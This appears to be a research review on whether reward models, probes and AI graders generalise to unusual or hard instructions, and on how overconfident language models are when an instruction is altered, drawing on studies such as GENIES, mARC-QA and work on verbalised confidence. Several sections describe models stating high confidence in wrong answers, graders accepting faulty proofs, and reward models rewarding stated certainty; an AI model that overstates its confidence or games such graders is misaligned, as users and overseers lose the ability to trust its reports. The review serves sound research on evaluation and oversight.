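The baseline uses no reward training and picks the response to which the language model assigns the higher probability per token. If a reward model gets 80% of pairs right, the baseline gets 70%, and capability is 95%, then elicitation is 84% (80/95) and differential elicitation is about 11% (10/95). Guessing between two responses is right half the time, so an elicitation near 50% is no better than chance.

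### From easy programs to hard ones

Many large changes between training and test tasks did little harm. A 30-billion-parameter model trained on Python problems got 84% of US history pairs right. Another, trained on easy visual pattern puzzles, scored 75% on much harder ones. Training on normal Python problems gave 96% elicitation on problems in an altered version of the language, which looks promising for technical instructions.

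Generalisation from easy to hard programming was worse. Clymer and colleagues defined difficulty by how many English speakers could evaluate the task, so hard programs represent work that developers can't get graded reliably. After training on easy programs, the reward model's differential elicitation on hard ones was −6%, meaning it did worse than the baseline, which had seen no graded examples.

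The trained model still judged hard programs much better than guessing, which would have scored −28%. These figures imply that it got roughly 70% of pairs right and the baseline roughly 75%. The model's ability to judge hard programs probably came from pretraining, and the easy examples added nothing to it. In an audit of the main programming set, a student also marked three of 21 examples as problematic, including one with comments that showed where the bugs were.

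### When the obedient answer is the unlikely one

In another shift, obeying the instruction no longer means giving the sort of answer that is common online. The training set combined everyday requests with multiple-choice questions from MMLU, where the better response is the correct answer. The test set used science questions with an instruction to answer wrongly, so obeying meant giving a false answer instead of a true one.

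The published figures imply that the trained model scored the obedient response higher in only about 10% of pairs, compared with 18% for the baseline. A model trained on examples of this test reached 95%, so the low score wasn't due to inability. The reward model was consistently grading responses on correctness instead of obedience. Farajidizaji and Raina gave newer models a similar instruction to choose a wrong option. The largest model usually obeyed, but it was writing answers rather than scoring them.

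Clymer and colleagues' best-known example is weaker evidence. The instruction is to name an animal that barks without using capital letters, but the prompt also mentions that an answer in capitals would earn $100. They report that reward models prefer blatantly disobedient responses when a prompt offers such a reward. But accuracy on this test was about 50% after the mixed training and 46% after training on maths. Both figures are close to chance, so the models mostly failed to distinguish obedient responses from disobedient ones and had little overall preference for either.

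The table shows further combinations in which the training had nothing to do with the test.

| Training set | Test | Trained model | Baseline | Capability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | Wrong answers on request | 42% | 18% | 95% |
| Programming | Questions that invite common misconceptions | 59% | 41% | 94% |
| Maths | Reward offered for disobeying | 46% | 48% | 92% |
| Pattern puzzles | Questions that invite errors of logic | 13% | 37% | 100% |

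The researchers conclude from results like these that reward models do not learn to score instruction-following by default and instead favour responses that resemble internet text. Across the 69 shifts, the trained models' accuracy correlated strongly with the baseline's (0.7) and hardly at all with capability (below 0.07). On the test pairs, the trained models agreed with the baseline 70% of the time and were right only 66%.

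The cause is less certain. If the models had learned to pick probable text because doing so worked during training, they should have repeated the baseline's mistakes most often where doing so had worked best. That relationship was weak (0.2). Clymer and colleagues suggest instead that training more easily picks up features that are common in pretraining data, such as a helpful tone. This would extend the habit view to the grader, but they say their evidence for it is weak too.

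Increasing model size helped only with the large changes. From 3 billion to 30 billion parameters, average accuracy on the probing tests did not improve, and the larger models' mistakes overlapped more with the baseline's.

Adding a few relevant examples often helped. On most of the shifts the researchers tried, replacing six of the 650 training examples with examples from the test's distribution completely changed the result. The coverage view would predict this. Developers can easily write and grade instructions to answer wrongly, but for hard programs they may have no reliable labels to add. The remedy also failed on the length test, where the model kept favouring short responses even when 10% of its training examples came from the set where the longer response was better.

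### Reading the score from internal representations

A model may represent whether a response follows an instruction even if its trained score doesn't reflect this. Clymer and colleagues therefore tested methods that look for such a representation directly. The most successful, mass mean shift, records the model's internal activity on good and bad responses, then subtracts the average for the bad ones from the average for the good ones. The result is a direction that should point from disobedience towards obedience. To judge a new pair of responses, the method checks whether the difference in activity between them points the same way.

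They compared the methods on the 15 shifts that make up the GENIES benchmark. Mass mean shift had an average differential elicitation of 12%, against 4% for standard tuning and −1% for guessing. Perfect transfer would have scored about 48%. (Averaging the published scores for the individual shifts gives slightly higher figures, 15% for mass mean shift and 8% for standard tuning.)

The table gives differential elicitation, in per cent, on four of the 15. Linear artificial tomography also finds a direction from good and bad examples, but in a different part of the network. Contrast-consistent search uses no labels and looks for a direction that separates "yes" from "no" answers to the same question.

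| Shift | Standard tuning | Mass mean shift | Linear artificial tomography | Contrast-consistent search | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to hard programs | −6 | −9 | −24 | −23 | −28 |
| Short to long responses | 0 | 63 | 53 | 60 | 52 |
| Wrong answers on request | −9 | −8 | −6 | 38 | 36 |
| Reward for disobeying | 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 2 |

Nearly two thirds of mass mean shift's advantage over standard tuning comes from the length test. Standard tuning got almost every pair wrong on that test because it had learned to favour short responses. Mass mean shift got about 60% right, so it avoided this shortcut but learned little in its place. Contrast-consistent search does only about as well as guessing on wrong answers, although its score there looks good.

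The researchers picked the 15 shifts partly because standard tuning had failed on them, so almost any other method had a good chance of looking better. In the wider averages, mass mean shift and standard tuning tied at 7% on the large changes, and mass mean shift led 14% to 9% on the probing tests. Even on the benchmark, mass mean shift was close to random or worse on six of the 15 shifts.

### From a faulty score to a faulty assistant

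A reward model that fails on unusual pairs won't necessarily produce an assistant that fails. If the assistant never writes the response that the reward model overrates, training can't reinforce it. But training searches for high-scoring responses, so it may find rare errors that an average accuracy figure hides. Clymer and colleagues likewise argue that a reward model used for training has to generalise well in the worst case. They tested only the reward models' scoring, and used small training sets and models that are now more than three years old.

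Sun, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Easy-to-Hard Generalization*, did train models on such scores, with much better results. They used maths problems graded from level 1 to level 5, and trained the reward models only on solutions to problems from levels 1 to 3. These reward models judged individual steps as well as final answers. They then used the scores to choose among sampled solutions, or as rewards in reinforcement learning.

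Their 7-billion-parameter model reached 34.0% on a test covering all five levels. Supervised training on every level had given a model of that size at most 31.4% with one answer per problem, but a vote among 256 answers raised that to 41.6%. A 34-billion-parameter model reached 52.5% with a score-weighted vote among 1,024 solutions, compared with 46.0% for a plain vote among 256. Some of that gain may come from the larger number of solutions, but the researchers also report clear improvements on levels 4 and 5 with equal numbers of solutions.

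The two studies are compatible. In ordinary maths problems, following the instruction means giving a correct solution, so a reward model that scores correctness ranks responses correctly on both easy and hard problems. Several of the severe failures in GENIES occurred on tests where a feature of the better responses in training, such as correctness or brevity, was instead a feature of the worse ones. A reward model could therefore transfer well to harder maths problems and still score 104 above 110 on the device manual.

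### Reward models and graders since 2025

More recent work has studied ordinary training, without a separate grader. *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (2025) sorted the questions of six benchmarks into ten difficulty levels and found that training helped less as the gap in difficulty between training and test questions widened. *Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?* (2026) trained Qwen models on simpler planning tasks and found that every method except plain supervised training improved performance on more complex ones.

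Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) wrote the closest successor to GENIES, *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*. They trained a probe on Llama 3.1's internal activity using easy statements about which of two numbers is larger, then tested whether it could pick the correct one of two solutions to a school maths problem. In some tests they gave one solution, chosen at random, an irrelevant feature: agreement from a character in the prompt, extra punctuation or a different tense.

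Accuracy fell most for the features that stood out most to the model, and none of the methods tested was reliable. Combining easy labels with unsupervised methods helped only partly. The paper argues that earlier tests were too optimistic because their datasets had no feature more prominent than truth, a criticism that could apply to the maths results from 2024. But its experiments used models without instruction tuning and allowed no written reasoning, so the result may not extend to the graders developers use now.

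Many of those graders are general chatbots prompted to act as judges. *IF-RewardBench* (Wen, Niu and colleagues, 2026) had 22 judges rank responses to 842 instructions by how well they met the constraints. It measured agreement with human annotations on a scale where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. Gemini 3 Pro scored 0.609 and people scored 0.755. Every dedicated reward model scored below 0.2, so, ignoring ties, each ordered fewer than 60% of pairs correctly. QwQ-32B, the model that Peng and colleagues used to check style and content during training, scored 0.356.

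For dedicated reward models, the finding from 2023 still looks broadly right, although low scores alone don't show whether the cause is misgeneralisation or inability. *RM-Distiller* (2026) gives some support to misgeneralisation. In its experiments, a standard reward model failed on a bias test by relying on superficial patterns, while one that learned from a stronger model's judgements did better. *GRAM* (2025) likewise found that reward models that write out their verdict generalised better than score-only models like those used in GENIES.

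Large prompted judges do much better, but Wen and colleagues found that the judges got worse as instructions had more constraints and as the responses improved. The benchmark leaves out instructions that need highly specialised knowledge, so it provides little evidence about expert technical work.

In *Variation in Verification* (2025), model graders rejected more correct answers as problems became harder, but their ability to catch wrong answers was not consistently linked to difficulty. In 39.1% of the wrongful rejections on hard problems, the grader had worked out its own answer and got it wrong. A developer could mistake such rejections for failures by the model being tested. Another study of harder problems found errors in the opposite direction.

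*Scaling Generative Verifiers For Natural Language Mathematical Proof Verification And Selection* (2025) reports the opposite error. Leading models judge proofs with over 90% accuracy on an established benchmark. GPT-5 was then tested on 48 proofs of two hard problems from the 2025 US mathematics olympiad. All 48 had critical errors, but GPT-5 accepted seven as correct. Its accuracy was 85%, yet training on its verdicts would have rewarded only faulty proofs.

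## How confident models are when they get an altered instruction wrong

A user who can't check an answer may go by how sure the model seems. If a model converts 40°C to 104 on the device manual's scale and reports 55% confidence, the user has a reason to look at the manual again, but probably won't if the model reports 95%. Most of the tests in earlier sections recorded only whether an answer was right, so they can't show how often models report low confidence in wrong answers.

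### Three readings of confidence

A model is calibrated if its confidence matches its success rate, so that 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are right. In *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) stress that calibration is a property of a whole set of answers and is separate from accuracy. A model that always states 70% confidence and is right 70% of the time is perfectly calibrated, even though its confidence can't be used to tell which answers are wrong.

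One way researchers measure a model's confidence is by the probability it gave to each token it wrote. The probability of a whole answer is the product of these probabilities, so it shrinks as the answer gets longer. For ten tokens at 90% each, it is 0.9^10, or about 35%. Taking the tenth root gives 90% again, which makes answers of different lengths comparable. The 2023 test with swapped Python names used token probabilities.

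Researchers can also ask the model to state its confidence as a percentage, or ask it the same question many times and count how often it gives the same answer. If 12 of 15 answers are 104, agreement is 80%, whether or not 104 is right.

Different measures of a model's confidence can disagree widely. Pawitan and Holmes (2025), in *Confidence in the Reasoning of Large Language Models*, asked three models from 2024 to score their confidence from 0 to 100. On 250 questions about whether an argument is logically valid, GPT-4o and GPT-4-turbo gave a score of 100 every time, although only 62% to 70% of their first answers were right. On questions about cause and effect, the Mistral model gave a score of at least 95 for 86% of its answers, but kept only 13% of them when told to think again carefully.

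The wording of that request mattered too. When the researchers explained that they always ask for a double check, and sent the request after the confidence question, the Mistral model kept 98% of its answers. Willingness to change an answer is therefore a poor measure of confidence on its own. The study shows that stated confidence can be far too high on ordinary questions, but it didn't test how altering a question affects that confidence.

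### How a pooled figure hides the altered items

The usual summary of calibration is the expected calibration error (ECE). Testers sort the answers into groups with similar confidence and compare each group's average confidence with its accuracy:

ECE = sum over all groups of (share of answers in the group) × |accuracy − average confidence|

In an invented example, a model converts 200 temperatures and gives 95% as its confidence each time. Half the prompts use the familiar Fahrenheit formula, and half use the manual's F = 2C + 30.

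| Conversions | Right | Stated confidence | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar formula (100) | 96% | 95% | 1 point too low |
| Manual's formula (100) | 60% | 95% | 35 points too high |
| All 200 | 78% | 95% | 17 points too high |

All the answers have the same confidence, so they form one group and the ECE is 17 points. That understates the model's overconfidence on the manual's altered formula by half. The ECE also depends on the mix of questions. With 190 familiar conversions and ten altered ones, the same success rates would give an overall accuracy of 94.2% and an ECE of 0.8 points. The model would look almost perfectly calibrated even though it was just as overconfident on the altered formula.

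If a model had the success rates in the table and its stated confidence was always 78%, its pooled ECE would be zero, even though it would be 18 points underconfident on the familiar formula and 18 points overconfident on the manual's. Testers therefore need to report confidence and accuracy separately for unaltered and altered items.

They should also use the same temperatures in both halves. Otherwise the altered half may contain harder sums, and the extra overconfidence could come from difficulty instead of the change of formula. With matched items, the effect of the edit is:

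change in overconfidence = (confidence − accuracy, altered) − (confidence − accuracy, original)

In the example, this is (95 − 60) − (95 − 96) = 36 points. A model that lowered its stated confidence to 60% on the unfamiliar formula would score (60 − 60) − (95 − 96) = 1 point, even with the same number of wrong answers.

Developers rarely publish even the pooled calibration figure. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense found no calibration results in the technical reports and model cards of nine model families, including those for GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. They describe this as an illustration rather than a complete survey. OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 did include calibration results.

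None of the studies in the rest of this section measured calibration on matched original and altered instructions. Some altered the items but only observed that wrong answers sounded confident, and others measured confidence without matched items.

### Recognising a response that breaks an instruction

In *Do LLMs estimate uncertainty well in instruction-following?*, Heo, Xiong and colleagues (2024) kept the instruction fixed and varied the response to test whether a model is less confident in a response that breaks a constraint than in one that meets it.

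They used AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct response gets a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen incorrect one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. If a model stated 95% confidence for each of its 60 right answers on the manual's formula and 94% for each of its 40 wrong ones, its AUROC would be 1, but its average confidence would be almost 35 points higher than its accuracy.

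They began with IFEval, the benchmark of checkable constraints, where the methods they tried scored close to chance. Such a result is hard to interpret because ordinary test responses differ in more than whether they follow a constraint. A response that exceeds a word limit, for example, is longer, which lowers its total probability. A model may also be unsure of the facts in a response but quite sure of its format, and a single confidence score mixes the two.

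Heo and colleagues therefore built controlled sets in which the responses that followed an instruction and those that broke it were otherwise similar. The violations were clear in the easy version and subtle in the hard one. Another set, called Realistic, used responses that the tested models had written.

One study compared six methods of estimating how confident a model is that it followed an instruction, using four small models. Some methods used the probabilities of the response's tokens, while others had the model judge whether the response followed the instruction. The researchers also trained a probe on the model's internal activity to predict whether the response followed the instruction. On clear violations, asking the model to judge worked better than using token probabilities. The probe was more reliable on the easy and realistic test sets, but every method struggled with subtle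 violations.

This matters for technical instructions because violations are often subtle. A response of 203 words looks much like one of 199, and a table with one date in the wrong format looks almost correct. If a model can't distinguish these cases, asking it for a confidence score won't help the user much.

But the study can't show whether confidence falls when an instruction changes, because its instructions stayed the same. Even if they had changed, AUROC wouldn't capture all of the effect, since a model could become far more overconfident after an edit and still separate right from wrong answers equally well. The models were also small and are now about two years old, so the result is weak evidence about current systems, especially those that reason before they answer.

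### A family puzzle with different numbers

In *Alice in Wonderland*, Nezhurina, Cipolina-Kun and colleagues (2024) came closer to the matched design but didn't score confidence. They told models how many brothers and sisters Alice has, then asked how many sisters her brother has. The answer is the number of Alice's sisters plus one, for Alice herself.

Researchers asked models how many sisters Alice's brother has, using four versions of the problem with different small numbers and running each many times. When Alice had four brothers and one sister, GPT-4 gave the right answer, 2, nearly every time. When she had four sisters and one brother, it almost never gave the right answer, 5. Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4o were also almost always right on some versions and almost always wrong on others, and many other models failed nearly every time on every version.

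The researchers describe the versions as differing only in their numbers, but two mention the brothers first and two the sisters. The order shouldn't make the puzzle harder either, so the swings still count as brittleness. Control questions make poor arithmetic an unlikely cause. When the researchers asked how many girls there were in total, which also requires adding one to the number of sisters, the models nearly always answered correctly.

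Many wrong answers came with strong assurances. Claude 3 Opus wrote that its reasoning contained no mistakes, and Cohere's Command R+ called a wrong solution "clear and unambiguous". Some of these assurances were spontaneous, while others followed prompts that asked for a confidence estimate. The study doesn't report how often wrong answers included them, or whether the same models expressed less confidence on the versions they could solve. The quotations therefore show that confident errors occur, but not how closely the models' confidence matches their accuracy.

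The repeated answers are more informative. On the version with four sisters, the most common answer over 60 runs was incorrect (4), even for GPT-4o. On the version with one sister, the stronger models mostly gave the correct answer, 2. Agreement between runs was therefore high on a wrong answer in one version and on the right answer in the other, as we would expect if models were as confident when wrong as when right. Nezhurina and colleagues used these counts to show that a majority vote wouldn't help. They didn't calculate a calibration score, but they released the raw responses, so others could.

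Later models did better on some versions. OpenAI's o1-preview solved a harder version about cousins nearly every time, but on a puzzle about circles of colleagues, its success rate ranged from under 60% to over 80% when only one number changed. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released after the puzzle was public, always solved three of the four original versions but did much worse on a close variant. The researchers suspect its training data included the original puzzle. They didn't measure whether the later models' confidence changed with their success rates.

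### Clinical questions that punish the usual response

*Limitations of large language models in clinical problem-solving arising from inflexible reasoning* (Kim, Podlasek and colleagues, 2025) measures models' confidence as well as their accuracy on mARC-QA, a set of 100 multiple-choice medical questions written for the study. In these questions, a familiar clue suggests a standard response, but another detail rules it out. In one, a patient takes blood thinners, which would normally raise the possibility of a brain bleed, but the question states that he has no brain. In others, the right choice is to ask for more information, or to judge a measurement against an unusual baseline instead of the textbook cutoff.

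Five physicians averaged 66%. The best models, DeepSeek-R1, DeepSeek-V3, Gemini 1.5 Pro and o1, scored between 48% and 52%.

Questions with an unusual baseline resemble the device manual because the prompt supplies a rule that differs from the familiar one. In one, a man who has always lived on a space station normally has a blood pressure of about 90/60. He appears to be asleep, and he has a blood pressure of 75/59 and a slow pulse. The right answer is the obvious first step of trying to wake him, but GPT-4o chose a drug that raises blood pressure. Its reply included his lower normal pressure, and 75 is low even by that standard, so the error isn't a clear case of ignoring an instruction, though Kim and colleagues present it as a lapse into habit.

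To measure confidence, Kim and colleagues asked each question 15 times, changing the patient's age by up to ten days, and counted how often the answers agreed. They report that the leading models were overconfident and smaller models even more so.

The method may exaggerate the models' confidence. Where possible, the researchers ran the models at a temperature of zero, at which a model always picks its most probable next word. A model that gave one answer a probability of 55% and the other 45% would then choose the first close to 100% of the time, since a few days' difference in age hardly changes the prompt. Running the same questions at a temperature of 1 would show how much of the apparent confidence came from this setting.

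They compared the results with those on 254 ordinary clinical questions and reported much worse results on mARC-QA. But the ordinary questions weren't mARC-QA items with the misleading detail removed, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the alteration. The comparison also relied on the Brier score, the average squared difference between confidence and outcome, where the outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. This score gets worse when accuracy falls, even if calibration is perfect. A model that states 95% confidence and is right 95% of the time scores about 0.05, while one that states 60% and is right 60% of the time scores 0.24.

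On the 20 questions that most of the physicians missed, Kim and colleagues called a model "confidently incorrect" if it answered correctly in at most four of the 15 runs. DeepSeek-R1 met this standard on 40% of them. The standard doesn't measure confidence, because a model could give different wrong answers across runs and still meet it. A model guessing at random among five options would meet it on about 84% of questions.

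Kim and colleagues also use these labels to defend their answer key. They argue that ambiguous or wrongly marked questions would have produced mixed results, whereas DeepSeek-R1 was consistently right or wrong on most of the 20 questions. This argument works for ambiguous questions but not for wrongly marked ones, because a model that always gives the right answer to such a question will be marked wrong every time. However, they also inspected the eight questions that DeepSeek-R1 and the physicians both clearly missed, and found no systematic flaws.

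Newer models seem to do better on these questions. In a follow-up, *Advances in LLM Reasoning Enable Flexibility in Clinical Problem-Solving*, Shidara, Prem and colleagues (2026) ran the same 100 questions on later models at their highest reasoning setting. Claude 4.1 Opus averaged 75%, which didn't differ significantly from the physicians' 66%. The same was true of GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4 Fast. With only five physicians, the human average could plausibly be anywhere from 55% to 75%.

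Shidara and colleagues found that newer reasoning models were generally better calibrated, though some overconfidence remained, particularly in smaller models. On the 20 questions that most physicians missed, Claude 4.1 Opus was consistently right on 55% and consistently wrong on 25%. These results suggest that models are not always overconfident when a familiar clue misleads them.

Some of the improvement may come from exposure to the questions, which were already public when several of these models were in development. Like the earlier study, the follow-up inferred confidence from agreement, used a temperature of zero where it could, and used unrelated ordinary questions as its baseline. It therefore shows better results on this test, but not how much a misleading detail changes a model's overconfidence.

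### Wrong answers where earlier models gave none

A model can also signal doubt by declining to answer. Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024), in *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, classed such responses as avoidant, separate from correct and incorrect ones. They tested 32 models from the GPT, LLaMA and BLOOM families, released between 2020 and 2023, on addition, anagrams, geography, science questions and practical edits such as rearranging a timetable.

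Larger and tuned models were right more often, but they also avoided fewer questions and gave more wrong answers that looked sensible. People who checked the outputs often missed these errors on difficult questions. Models that could solve very hard questions still failed some that people find simple, so users couldn't judge from a question's difficulty when to distrust the answer.

A model can refuse less often without its answers becoming less trustworthy. Suppose an older model gets 30 of 100 questions right, avoids 50 and gets 20 wrong, while a newer one gets 60 right, avoids five and gets 35 wrong. The newer model makes more errors in total, but 37% of its answers are wrong, compared with 40% of the older model's. Whether users are worse off depends on how much harm an error does compared with a missing answer.

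The avoidance category also includes text that merely failed to address the question. Base models produce a lot of this because they only continue a prompt. Some of the fall in avoidance may therefore come from models learning to answer at all, rather than becoming less cautious. The study includes nine exact pairs of base and tuned models, three from LLaMA and six from BLOOM, which help to separate the effect of tuning from that of size. These pairs can't show whether a base model was uncertain when it failed to address the question.

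Zhou and colleagues tested matched rewordings by asking for each task in 15 natural wordings. Larger and tuned models gave more stable results across the wordings, although some variation remained at every level of difficulty. But the researchers recorded only whether a model answered and whether it was right, and they didn't test edits that change a rule. Their results therefore can't show whether a model that answers 104 after such an edit is as confident as it was before.

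## Where the overconfidence comes from and what reduces it

Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense trace overconfidence to tests that give no credit for admitting doubt, to instruction tuning and preference training, and to tuned models' tendency to rate an answer more highly when it appears as their own. Another explanation is that a model's internal activity contains a fair estimate of its chance of being right, but its stated confidence doesn't reflect that estimate. All four explanations could be true. The evidence comes from ordinary questions, so applying it to an edited rule like the one in the device manual is an extrapolation.

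### Grading that gives "I don't know" no credit

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) compares language models to students taking an exam that gives 1 point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong or blank one. If a model's best answer has a 30% chance of being right, giving it scores 0.3 points on average, while "I don't know" scores nothing. Guessing therefore scores higher on average whenever there is any chance of being right.

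They checked ten widely used benchmarks. Nine, including IFEval, graded answers only as right or wrong, with no credit for admitting ignorance. The exception was WildBench, where a language model grades responses against a list of criteria and may give partial credit.

Their remedy is to state a confidence threshold t in the prompt and deduct t ÷ (1 − t) points for a wrong answer. A model with a chance p of being right then gets, on average:

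expected score = p − (1 − p) × t ÷ (1 − t)

This is above zero only if p is greater than t. With a threshold of 75%, a wrong answer costs 3 points. (The paper gives a penalty of 2 for this threshold, which doesn't match its own formula.)

| Chance of being right | Expected score, no penalty | Expected score, penalty of 3 | Score for "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.30 | −1.80 | 0 |
| 75% | 0.75 | 0 | 0 |
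| 95% | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0 |

Kalai and colleagues support the argument with a proof and a survey of benchmarks, but they did not train models under the two kinds of grading to compare them. The argument is also a better explanation of why a model answers when it is unsure than of why it then states 95% confidence. If a reward depends only on whether the answer is right, the model earns the same amount whatever percentage it states. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) therefore classes such a reward as having no built-in bias towards overconfidence or underconfidence.

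A training experiment mostly supports this. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, trained Qwen3-8B on maths problems with a reward for correct answers only. Its expected calibration error (ECE) fell slightly on maths tests, from 34.4 to 31.5 points, and rose on general questions, from 46.9 to 51.5. The model's developer had already tuned it, and most of the miscalibration was there before the experiment began. Right-or-wrong grading did not remove that earlier miscalibration, but something else may have caused it.

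### Reward models that favour high stated confidence

Preference training may be one cause of the overconfidence. In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) took pairs of responses from RewardBench, a test of reward models that marks one response in each pair as better. They made two copies of a response, added a confidence score between 7 and 10 to one and between 0 and 3 to the other, and had reward models rate both.

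The reward models consistently gave a higher score to the copy with the higher confidence, even when the response was the worse one of its pair. An assistant trained on these scores would learn to state high confidence in bad responses as well as good ones.

Leng and colleagues also compared two pairs of models before and after preference training, on common-sense multiple-choice questions. The models with only supervised tuning gave a wide range of confidence scores. After preference training, their scores were mostly near the top of the scale.

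In a larger comparison, *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, June 2026) tested the base and tuned versions of six open models on MMLU, using the probabilities the models gave to the four answer letters. Tuning raised average accuracy from 68% to 72% and average ECE from 6.2 to 19.3 points. Putting the question in the usual chat format, with separate turns for user and assistant, raised ECE further, to 22.0 points. The tuned versions had been through every stage of their developers' tuning, so the comparison can't show how much of the rise came from preference training.

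The base models did much worse when they had to state their confidence as a percentage. Their average ECE rose to about 39 points, compared with 61 for the tuned models in chat format. Both figures are high partly because the researchers asked about all four options for each question, and three of the four are wrong. But the base models had no preference training, so preference training can't be the only reason stated percentages are unreliable.

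Preference training also seems to penalise hedging rather than reward a confident tone. In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), a reward model gave plain statements an average score of 4.03, statements with added expressions of certainty 0.82, and hedged statements −1.86. Human raters showed the same bias against hedging, but they didn't favour expressions of certainty. The results from Leng and colleagues are compatible with this, since a confidence score of 2 out of 10 is a strong hedge.

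This bias could discourage a useful warning in the device manual example. A response such as "110, but this scale differs from ordinary Fahrenheit, so please check the formula" might score lower than a plain "110". A plain "104" would also avoid the penalty for hedging.

### The same answer as the model's or the user's

Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense used the chat format to test whether a model rates its own answers too highly. They showed the model a question with an answer and asked how confident it was that the answer was correct. The answer appeared either in the assistant's turn, as if the model had just given it, or in the user's message.

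On GSM8K, the set of school maths problems, the models' confidence was 19.5 percentage points higher when the answer appeared as their own, and ECE was 14.2 points higher. These figures are averages over six models, with confidence measured as the probability that a model replies "true" when asked whether the answer is correct. When the models stated their confidence as a percentage instead, the increases were 10.1 points for confidence and 8.0 points for ECE.

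The effect varied widely between models. With the first method, the GSM8K difference in confidence was 36.6 points for Llama 3.1 70B but only 2.2 for Gemma 3 27B. On MMLU, GPT-5.2's stated percentage was 11.2 points higher and its ECE was 8.7 points higher for answers presented as its own.

The researchers suggest that the model treats the fact that it gave an answer as evidence that the answer is correct. The four options of an MMLU question exclude one another, so the model's confidence in them should add up to 100%. But the average total was between 135% and 243% when the options came from the user, and between 198% and 315% when they appeared as the model's own, depending on how the researchers measured confidence.

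The MMLU results warrant some caution because the researchers placed each of the four options in the assistant's turn, so the model's "own" answers included ones it would never have chosen. Since three quarters of these answers were wrong, anything that lowered confidence in every answer would have improved calibration. GSM8K is a better test because the models wrote the answers themselves. The request for a percentage also differs slightly between the two versions, with "your answer" in one and "the answer" in the other.

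Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, found a similar effect with a different method. They had Gemma 3 12B choose between two possible latitudes for a city, then asked for a final answer. The second prompt either showed the model's first choice or replaced it with "xx", and in some versions it added advice that supposedly came from another model. Showing the model its first choice raised its confidence in that choice by 0.21 on a scale from 0 to 1. The model changed its answer 13.1% of the time when the prompt showed its first choice and 32.5% of the time when the prompt hid it.

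The effect depended on whose answer the prompt said it was. When the prompt attributed the first answer to another model, Gemma changed it 33.2% of the time if it was visible and 31.3% if it was hidden, a difference that was not significant.

Another version is closer to the device manual because the prompt contained all the information needed, a list of the latitudes of 400 invented cities. Gemma again changed its answer less often when it could see its first choice (17.2% of the time, against 33.2% when it couldn't). However, Gemma had no prior about the latitudes of invented cities, so the test doesn't show what happens when the prompt contradicts something familiar.

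A model will sometimes give up its own answer. On an easy task, choosing the even number from a pair, the researchers replaced the model's first answer with the wrong one, and the model switched away from it 74.5% of the time. Gemma gave too much weight to disagreement. When its first choice was hidden, opposing advice lowered its confidence about 2.6 times as much as the adviser's stated accuracy justified, while supporting advice had close to the right effect. A user's objection may therefore get a wrong 104 corrected, but it may also lead the model to abandon a correct 110 because the user expected ordinary Fahrenheit.

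### An internal estimate that the stated figure leaves out

A model could also be overconfident because the part of its activity that predicts success has little influence on the confidence percentage it writes. Miao and Ungar (2026) looked for this in three families of models with seven or eight billion parameters, in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*.

Each model answered the same questions 50 times, which gave its success rate on each question. A linear probe was then trained to predict this rate from the model's internal activity before it began to answer. For the base version of Qwen2.5-7B, the best probe reached an R² of 0.55 on new questions, where 1 is a perfect prediction. A separate probe predicted the model's stated confidence, with an R² of up to 0.85.

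Each probe identifies a direction in the model's internal activity. Cosine similarity measures how closely two directions align, and is 1 if they are the same, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. For the two Qwen probes, it stayed below 0.04 in every layer. Miao and Ungar conclude that the model has the information it needs to state its confidence accurately but fails to use it.

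The low cosine is weaker evidence than it sounds. A model's internal activity has thousands of dimensions, and two random directions in such a space are almost always nearly perpendicular. Two signals can also rise and fall together across questions, for example if both are high on easy ones, even when their probes point in different directions. Miao and Ungar therefore also compared sets of ten directions for each signal, and found them about as separate as random sets. This rules out some kinds of overlap, but not a correlation between the two signals.

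The study also found that the prompt affected how closely the directions for high confidence and high accuracy aligned. When the model only rated its confidence, the two directions partly agreed, with a cosine of up to 0.26. When it had to rate its confidence and solve the problem in one response, they opposed each other, with a cosine as low as −0.63. In both cases, the model gave its rating before solving the problem. The study therefore measures confidence in being able to answer a question, which can differ from confidence in a finished answer.

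### Confidence in the familiar task

None of these studies tested confidence after a rule-changing edit, so this explanation is an inference. If a model silently replaces the manual's formula with the Fahrenheit one, it may state the confidence that would suit an ordinary Fahrenheit conversion, which it nearly always gets right.

Apart from lucky coincidences, such as the one at 10 degrees, a right answer depends on two things:

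chance of being right = chance of using the stated rule × chance of carrying it out correctly

Suppose the model carries out either formula correctly 98% of the time. When the manual states the ordinary Fahrenheit formula, the model always uses it, so 98% of its answers are right. When the manual states an edited version, the model uses that version only 60% of the time, so about 59% of its answers are right (0.60 × 0.98). If it states 98% confidence in both cases, it is calibrated on the ordinary formula and overconfident by about 39 points on the edited one, because the 98% reflects only how reliably it carries out a formula and leaves out the chance that it used the wrong one.

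Some results from earlier sections make this plausible. Jang and colleagues found reasoning models that dismissed an unusual condition as a typing error and then solved the famous problem it resembled. Kalai and colleagues cite "What's heavier, a pound of feathers or a pound of lead?" as a question that may mislead a model because it is rare in the training data. However, a model that notices an odd condition before dismissing it has a reason for doubt, and its stated confidence might fall.

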